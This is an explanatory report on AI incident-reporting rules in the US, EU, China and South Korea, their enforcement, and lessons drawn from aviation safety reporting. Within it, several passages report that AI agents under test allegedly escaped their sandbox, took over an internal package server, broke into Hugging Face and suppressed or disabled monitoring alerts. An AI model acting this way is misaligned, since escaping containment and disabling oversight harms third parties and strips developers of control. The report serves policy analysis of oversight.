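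The recommendation not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems may be the hardest to follow. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that such reliance had become normal industry practice because of the volume of data. Human reviewers can still read a random sample and plant misbehaviour to test whether the automated monitor detects it.

Under the last three practices, companies coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer reports that channels exist for sharing information about both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. All of this is voluntary, so no law requires companies to follow these practices or to apply the widest American definition of a reportable AI failure.

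### Where the federal process stands in December 2026

Michael's reporting process was still unfinished in mid-November. He was working with AI companies on standard protocols, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article by Emergent, which sells AI tools for building software. On 3 December, the White House published deadlines that six companies had accepted under a voluntary agreement from September, but none of them concerns incident reporting (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic must each form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, a board committee's review should follow by 31 January 2027.

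The administration has meanwhile moved from threatening AI companies towards protecting them. According to Emergent, the task force advised federal agencies in November to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage them to volunteer information about critical incidents. Officials reportedly thought that existing enforcement might discourage companies from sharing it. Emergent is a weak source for government policy, but *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (Marchive, 2026) also reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

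Stan (2026) reports in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* that a White House memo dated 7 December calls on agencies to spend the next 12 months encouraging companies to share information about cyber threats voluntarily, including incidents they have no legal duty to disclose. Under the memo, agencies should examine their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring, while companies remain responsible for fixing the flaws they report.

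The memo tells agencies to propose protections, so it is not yet a safe harbour. A company that reports before an agency has adopted any protections could still face enforcement by that agency. It is also unclear how far a policy on cyber threats would protect a report about something like the false murder tip, which involved no hacking. A White House memo cannot stop a private person from suing or a state attorney general from investigating.

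An older federal protection is also in doubt. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shielded companies from some liability when they shared data about threats with the government. Stan reports that Congress let the law lapse in January 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, wrote in November that it was due to expire the following month. Companies would need to check whether it is in force before relying on it.

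EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026) says that on 12 November the task force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks against them. Victims often have the first evidence of an attack, as Hugging Face did, but may not know that an AI agent is behind it. Their reports would be most useful if officials could match them with reports from developers.

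NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the institute's longer-term plans after a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents, and to work on information sharing and on how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility.

### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can turn these expectations into a general federal duty. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Companies would have to report the behaviour whether or not it caused harm, so the bill could cover events that the state laws miss. It had been introduced but not enacted when they wrote in mid-September.

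Two other proposals would affect reporting less directly. One would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the commerce secretary seek evidence of their precautions. The other, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Greater liability would give companies a stronger reason to prevent such attacks, but also to keep quiet about them unless reporting brought some protection. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

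### China and South Korea

China and South Korea have binding rules with short deadlines, but the shortest ones apply to cybersecurity incidents in general.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| China: cybersecurity incident reporting measures | An incident graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 2 hours for central government bodies; 4 hours for most other network operators |
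| China: generative AI measures | A public service produces illegal content, or someone uses it for illegal activity | No fixed number of hours or days |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | No single event; developers of the largest models must submit the results of their safety work | No deadline for individual incidents |
| South Korea: Network Act | A hacking attack or similar intrusion affecting an online service provider | 24 hours from learning of it |

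China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, brought its incident reporting measures into force on 1 November 2025. An incident can qualify as "relatively major" if it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, roughly $700,000. California's threshold for property damage is more than a thousand times higher. The measures cover incidents caused by software faults as well as attacks, so an AI failure could qualify. The operator must report the incident, then send a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with it. Officials may reduce or waive penalties for an operator that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time.

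China's generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, are more specific to AI but mostly concern content. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exclude research and development not offered to the public. If a Chinese laboratory's unreleased agents escaped from a test, any duty to report would therefore come from the cybersecurity measures, which would not require a report if the damage was small.

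South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. For models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This submission is more like the safety framework that California requires of large developers than like an incident report. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

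If a developer's test agents broke into a South Korean online service, the service would have 24 hours to report the intrusion to the ministry or the Korea Internet & Security Agency. If personal data leaked, the service might also have to file a second report within 72 hours. The developer might not have to make either report if its own systems were unaffected, so the authorities could learn of the attack within a day without learning that an AI agent was responsible.

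### The Paris Call

Sharing alerts between countries would help connect a victim's report with a developer's. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. A company that has signed should still decide who will send such an alert and to whom, because its legal deadlines will still come from national, state and EU law.

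## What becomes public and who enforces the duty

When a developer reports a failure to the state of California, the public may learn nothing about it. The report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from the state's public records law, so the office can refuse a journalist who asks for a copy.

### Where a report goes

The office must review the reports that developers file. The office or the Attorney General may then pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's security and national security. The records exemption also covers whistleblower reports and the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers submit.

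The public gets a yearly summary of incidents, first due on 1 January 2027 according to an official listing, the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary must combine the incidents and leave out names and anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

Summarizing incidents well without revealing the companies involved will be hard, because so few companies have trained a model above the computing threshold. If the first summary covers two incidents and one involves agents escaping from a hacking test, most readers will guess the company. The office could avoid that by saying very little. The Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and others lists how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

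New York and Illinois also exempt incident reports from their public records laws. New York's AI office will publish its own yearly report. The Illinois Attorney General receives each incident report directly, while California's Attorney General depends on the emergency office to forward them.

The EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and it does not require anyone to publish reports of serious incidents. The European Commission could choose to publish patterns found in those reports.

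### Penalties and who can bring a case

Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, depending on how serious the violation is. The penalty applies to a developer that fails to report an incident or publish a required document, breaks its own safety framework, or makes a prohibited false statement. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

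The rule on false statements is broader than the rule on incidents. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

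New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and its Attorney General brings the cases. Illinois, like California, penalizes only large developers for failing to report.

European fines can be far larger. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For high-risk systems, Article 99 of the Act lists the duties whose breach can bring a fine on the same scale. The list includes the deployer's duties but does not name Article 73, which requires providers to report. A provider's penalty for failing to report will therefore depend largely on each country's own rules, although a provider with no reporting procedure at all would breach a duty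 that is on the list.

Penalties deter violations only if someone notices them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply with the law. It predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and this has largely been true in the law's first year.

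### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Both accusations concern OpenAI's safety frameworks, not its incident reports, which outsiders cannot see.

In February 2026 the Midas Project objected to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model was the first OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities, and that the company had released the model without them.

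OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its own experts had found that this model lacked that ability. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

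The dispute shows how the law gives companies a reason to write vague rules. A company writes the rules that bind it, and if one turns out to be unclear, the company can argue for the reading that suits it. A court could reject OpenAI's reading, but only if the Attorney General brought a case.

The September allegation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that commits it to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk and giving each risk a tier from one to three. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company's next three major releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, all came without these tiers. The Midas Project counts three violations and stresses that one of the missing categories is loss of control.

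OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and it says the newer document explains how its practices fit legal requirements. But the older framework has no category for loss of control, so an assessment under it cannot have filled that gap. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework. On the published record, this is the stronger of the two complaints.

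The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 had become public.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, officials turned to older laws. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the experimental model as "released", although OpenAI was still testing it. On 29 September, a public-interest legal non-profit sued OpenAI in a California court over the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company the next day and sued it himself on 16 November.

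In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was flawed, while assuring the public that it had the tests under control. The office also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. No court has ruled on these allegations. The table compares the main ones with what OpenAI has said or published.

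| What the state alleges | What OpenAI has said or published |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack | Its August report records warnings on 27 June and 5 July, and concedes that some could have prompted a faster response |
| By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack | Its August report says that its own alert on 19 July led to the discovery, and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day |
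| OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but has made only 27 cases public | It says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address such behaviour |
| OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages | It says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and will continue to |

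The figure of 27 comes from Xinhua's summary of the filing, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Nobody outside the case can tell how serious the other 50 or more incidents were. An agent that briefly reached a blocked website and an agent that took over a server could each count as one incident. At the press conference announcing the suit, Bonta said that OpenAI had failed to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

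OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers have disclosed similar failures. Those failures may be a reason to sue more companies, but they do not answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards.

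Boone reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Of the known events, this may come closest to SB 53's deception category of critical safety incident, depending on how the agents did it. OpenAI may have filed a report about it, but the public cannot know because such reports are confidential.

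### Why the state did not rely on SB 53

The complaint's cover lists two laws, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights shared by many people.

Both have advantages over SB 53. The state's emergency office had already said that the breach fell below the reporting threshold, so a claim for failing to report would have been at a disadvantage from the start. SB 53 also provides for penalties but not for a court order to change how a company tests its models, which is what Bonta mainly wants. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a business practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company meant no harm, whereas SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

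The penalties are smaller. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove because the known damage is modest. Hugging Face says the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

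SB 53 could still play a part, because a company can break the Unfair Competition Law by breaking another law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies, which SB 53 can penalise if those policies are part of the company's published framework. But when California's best-known AI failure reached court, the state led with laws that it could have used before SB 53 existed. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it in 2024 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the narrower law leaves room for experiment and builds rules around demonstrated risks. However, the law did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face breach, even though it was a demonstrated risk.

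### Candour and liability

A report frank enough to help other developers can also help a plaintiff. For example, the complaint in California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's own disclosures, including its admission of more than 80 incidents and its October statement about disabled monitoring.

But the state is also suing over what OpenAI allegedly concealed. If the company had announced in June that agents were escaping from its tests, it would have been harder to accuse it of misleading the public, but easier to accuse it of continuing despite the escapes.

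The exemption from public records law does little to ease this conflict. It keeps a journalist from getting the state's copy of a report, but someone who sues the company can still demand the company's copy. Companies sometimes have their lawyers commission the investigation so that they can claim legal privilege over the findings, but courts can reject that claim. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give a consultant's report on its data breach to customers who were suing it. The risk of such an order encourages companies to put less in writing.

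Three kinds of protection could make candour less costly.

GovAI recommends testing a limited safe harbour, which would protect a company from specified penalties if the company reported promptly and fully. Its usefulness would depend on which penalties it covered, since protection from a regulator's fine means little to a company whose main fear is a lawsuit from its victims.

Under aggregated reporting, a trusted body would collect the reports and publish only the patterns. This makes it harder for a plaintiff to trace a failure to a company, but it can also remove details that other developers could learn from. They would learn little from reading that "several test environments had network weaknesses" if the report left out that agents had used a shared store of software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet.

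A legal privilege would keep the report itself out of court. Congress has already created one for cyber incident reports in the 2022 law on critical infrastructure, though the law's reporting duty has not yet taken effect. Under that law, courts may not admit a company's report as evidence, and plaintiffs may not demand the report or documents written solely to prepare it. They can still demand the company's logs and ordinary records.

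Critics object that such rules shield negligence. OpenAI's responders found agents misusing Artifactory on 27 June and let the tests continue. If a report filed in July had given OpenAI immunity for everything in it, nobody could have held the company responsible for that decision. Victims also have a claim to the facts. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

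The objection is strong against immunity for the conduct but much weaker against privilege for the report. Under a rule like the one for critical infrastructure, a plaintiff could still obtain OpenAI's logs, question its staff and prove that it had ignored warnings. The plaintiff would lose only the company's own summary. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a more candid report, provided that the company loses the protection if it leaves out something important. The protection would not persuade every company to be candid, because a candid report can still show an investigator where to look.

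### What public databases add

Since official reports are confidential, most public knowledge of AI failures comes from collections of news stories. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs one of these, the AI Incident Database, which has been public since 2020. Anyone can submit a link to a published account. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database, so a widely reported failure may have dozens of articles grouped under a single incident. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025.

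The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies more on automation. Its software scans news articles from around the world, picks out those that seem to describe harm or a risk of harm from AI, and groups articles about the same event. This lets it gather thousands of events, far more than human editors could, but it can also group articles wrongly or mistake commentary for an event.

People often cite counts of reported incidents as evidence of how fast AI failures are increasing. Stanford University's AI Index, for example, used the AI Incident Database to report 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The number of failures may well have risen, but the count would also rise if journalists grew more interested in AI or more volunteers submitted links to the database. The count also doesn't account for how many people use AI. If ten times as many people use a product and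 twice as many incidents reach the news, the product may have become safer.

If OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times and disclosed 27 cases, as California's complaint alleges, then collections like these, built from published accounts, could contain at most about a third of the incidents. Failures that look like ordinary decisions are probably even less visible. A mother rejected by a hiring tool is unlikely to learn that software was involved, so the failure is unlikely to be reported.

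The databases are better as catalogues of what can go wrong. A hospital planning to buy a transcription tool can look up how similar tools have failed, and one well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure is possible.

The OECD has also tried to improve the underlying records with a common reporting framework, published in February 2025. The framework lists 29 pieces of information about an incident, seven of them mandatory. They include the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the AI system. California's report has only four items and would leave most of the 29 fields empty. If several countries adopted the framework, officials could compare failures in different countries without first working out whether the reports used words in the same way.

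### When a company stays silent

If a company does not report a failure and no journalist hears of it, the state may learn of it only from an employee. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who disclose dangers or violations, and from using contracts to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors on the disclosures every three months. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

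The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

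An engineer who maintained OpenAI's Artifactory server might have learned on 5 July that agents had taken control of it. Maintaining a package store may not count as addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company also probably broke no duty by not reporting the takeover. The engineer would therefore have had to argue, six days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, that the takeover pointed to a catastrophic danger.

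California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of any law to the authorities. New York's general law extends to former employees and many independent contractors. Neither offers much protection to someone who reports a dangerous near miss that broke no rule.

Protection also depends on whom the worker tells. SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to the press. EU law offers broader protection. Since August 2026, its whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act, and they protect contractors and job applicants as well as employees. The AI Office also runs a channel for anonymous tips. If a worker reports to the authorities and they take no appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months, the worker may go public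 and remain protected.

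## Aviation: how protected reports and independent investigations work

For fifty years, civil aviation has dealt with the problem that admitting mistakes can create liability. In the United States, airlines and other operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can also report mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA. The NTSB investigates accidents and publishes its conclusions, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, decides whether to change the rules.

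Reporting, investigation and regulation depend on each other. Confidential reports to NASA can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but nobody verifies them. The NTSB's investigators establish what happened, usually after a crash. Neither agency can order an airline to change anything, so both need a regulator that acts on what they find.

### What operators must report

The US federal regulation *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR) requires an operator to notify the NTSB immediately of any accident, defined as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers substantial damage. The operator must also immediately report listed serious incidents, many of which harm nobody. These include a failure of the flight controls, a fire in flight, an airliner landing on a taxiway, and the loss of more than half of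 the cockpit displays.

This list names technical events that experience has shown to be dangerous, while the state AI laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. A similar list for AI might include an agent reaching the internet from a closed test or gaining administrator rights over its developer's servers.

The operator must also keep the wreckage, the flight recorders and all its internal documents about the event until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. It may move wreckage only to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage. After an accident it has 10 days to file a written report. California's AI law has no comparable rule on preserving evidence.

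### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots.

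The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but recognised that its role in punishing pilots who break the rules would discourage people from using it, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding.

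NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form, online or on paper. A separate strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the form within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics.
3. If the report describes a hazard that someone should fix, NASA removes identifying details and sends an alert to whoever has the authority to fix it.
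4. Analysts choose some reports for closer study and may telephone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as a dated receipt, deletes its own record of the name and destroys the original report. A version without names may go into a public database.

Reports of crimes and accidents are the exception. NASA passes those to the authorities with the names still attached.

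The reporter gets two kinds of protection, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA won't ask NASA for the report or use it in a case against the reporter. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, perhaps from a controller, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence. To qualify, the pilot must show that:

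- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The words "should have known" mean that a pilot cannot gain more time by failing to check. The waiver binds only the FAA, so it does not stop an employer from dismissing the pilot or a passenger from suing.

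NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports, including 106,087 in 2023, and has issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. An AI office that invited reports of near misses would need people who could similarly pick out the few that warrant an alert.

### From a report to a changed procedure

One of the alerts in NASA's briefing concerned the airspace around Chicago. Aircraft waiting to land often fly loops called holding patterns, and in 2023 NASA warned the FAA that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the loop at a radio beacon called Gipper. A crew could follow its chart correctly and still turn the opposite way from what the controller expected. The FAA's charting office confirmed the discrepancy, said it was telling the Chicago controllers, and expected to correct the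 charts by 5 October.

That correction was easy to make, and nobody had a reason to oppose it. Change took much longer after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013 close to Reagan National Airport (DCA) in Washington. Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, recounts what followed in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

A working group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or removing part of Route 4, a helicopter route along the Potomac River. A helicopter at the route's maximum height, over the eastern shore, would pass only about 75 feet below an aeroplane landing on one of the runways. FAA managers did not adopt the proposal, and group members recalled getting no explanation. The FAA also refused to mark danger areas on the helicopter chart, because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground.

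On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter on Route 4 hit an airliner approaching that runway, killing 67 people. The NTSB published urgent recommendations on 11 March, and three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts. The new procedure was much like the one the controllers had proposed about twelve years earlier, after the near miss.

### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB can subpoena evidence, so unlike the outside investigators at OpenAI, it does not need an invitation. It does need the expertise of manufacturers and airlines, which it gets through what it calls the party system. Companies involved in an accident can supply specialists, who report to the NTSB during the investigation. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that nobody in a legal role may take part. The companies' representatives must certify that they are not there to prepare for a lawsuit.

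The parties help gather the facts and check the factual reports for accuracy, but they take no part in the analysis. They may propose their own conclusions, which go into a public file along with the factual reports. The Board then discusses the final report at a public meeting. The manufacturer can therefore explain how its machine works without deciding what went wrong.

The Board's recommendations are not binding. The U.S. Code section *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* gives the secretary 90 days to say whether the department will adopt each recommendation fully, partly or not at all. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives rates between 80% and 83% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* lists 131 new recommendations that year and 1,436 investigative reports.

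Congress has also barred the use of any part of a Board report in civil suits for damages. eCFR's *Definitions* applies this bar to the Board's own conclusions, including the probable cause, but leaves the investigators' factual reports admissible. A bereaved family can therefore use the investigators' findings of fact but has to prove fault itself. Congress took a similar approach to cyber incident reports in its 2022 law on critical infrastructure.

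Even the NTSB does not always get the information it requests. Homendy told Congress that during the Washington investigation, the FAA repeatedly failed to provide information or gave incomplete answers, sometimes after agreeing to cooperate. Some FAA staff were so afraid of retaliation that they spoke to investigators only because they had retired or were about to.

### Does the system work?

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight, worldwide, fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Over those decades airlines also got more reliable engines, better simulators and devices that warn of mountains and other aircraft, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from confidential reports.

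The best evidence that ASRS works is a record of specific changes. NASA says the system contributed to the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical phases of flight, and to training that encourages junior crew to speak up. It accepts that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". NASA is assessing its own programme, although corrections such as the one at Gipper leave written records.

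The reports cannot show how often a type of event happens. Several people may report one event, and many events go unreported. The number of reports also depends on how much air traffic there is. ASRS received 39% fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019 because the pandemic reduced flying. NASA also warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports.

The Washington collision is a rare case in which pilots' reports can be compared with instrument recordings. The figures come from Homendy, and the reports come from programmes that airlines run alongside ASRS.

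| Source | What it counted near the airport | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports, 2020–24 | Close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | About 1.5 |
| Radar data, 2018–25 | Helicopters on two routes passing within 500 feet of an aeroplane | 5.6 |
| Ground receivers, 2023–25 | Cockpit instructions to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | About 15 |
| FAA's automated risk system, 2021–24 | Helicopters and aeroplanes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

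Anyone relying on the voluntary reports would have badly underestimated how often helicopters and airliners came close, although the rows measure different things and so can't be used to calculate what share of close calls pilots left out. The Army had even less information, because pilots in the helicopter's brigade had not filed a single hazard report in the year before the crash. Research on other pilots suggests that people stay silent because reporting takes effort, they fear the consequences, or they doubt that anything will change.

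But more data would not have been enough, because the FAA already had most of these figures and did not use them to look for this risk. Its automated system produced 874 preliminary reports for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers, who were mainly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near collision. The weakness extends beyond helicopters. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* quotes a government audit that found the FAA had no integrated approach to analysing cases where aircraft or vehicles wrongly enter a runway.

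Many helicopter operators also did not know that they had set off alarms in airliners' cockpits. One changed its procedures as soon as it found out. The NTSB now wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in a close call while the data still exist. The Hugging Face breach showed that AI needs the same kind of notification.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX disaster, by contrast, happened because the regulator relied on Boeing to tell it what mattered. The plane entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, so a single fault could trigger it repeatedly.

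The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. During development Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this. They agreed to Boeing's request to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, cut the power to the motor that was moving the nose and landed safely. Their report of the fault did not mention this emergency procedure. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, met the same fault and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. As with TWA 514, an earlier crew had survived the same problem, but the people who needed to know about it were not told.

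The FAA then instructed pilots on how to respond to such a fault, but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so. After an 18-month investigation, a committee of the US House of Representatives blamed both Boeing's concealment and the FAA's weak oversight.

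Confidential reporting could not have prevented the first crash, because pilots could not report concerns about software they had never heard of. In November 2018, after that crash, an American captain complained to ASRS that the manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Independent investigation was too slow to prevent the second crash. Indonesia's investigators published their final report on the first in October 2019, seven months after the crash in Ethiopia. Someone therefore needs the power to take a machine out of service while the investigation is still under way.

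AI regulators depend on the companies they oversee even more than the FAA did. In California no official has to approve a model before its release, and OpenAI alone decided when to restart its tests after the Artifactory takeover.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

In 2016, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed an equivalent of the NTSB for algorithms. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports, much as aviation and other industries do. GovAI's proposals for near-miss reports, safe harbours and independent investigations would recreate most of the aviation system.

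NASA runs a similar reporting system for railway workers, and notes that people in healthcare, firefighting and cybersecurity have built their own. But AI differs from aviation in several ways that affect which parts of aviation's approach are worth copying.

| In aviation | In AI | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A few manufacturers build most airliners | A few developers train the strongest models, but thousands of firms build products on them | An investigator could get to know the main developers, but not every product |
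| Aircraft of one design fly for decades | Many customers share one model, but the developer may change it within weeks | A repair can reach everyone at once, but a lesson can go out of date |
| Reporters are trained, and many have a licence to protect | Engineers have no licence, and users may not recognise a failure | Waiving a penalty gives people less reason to report |
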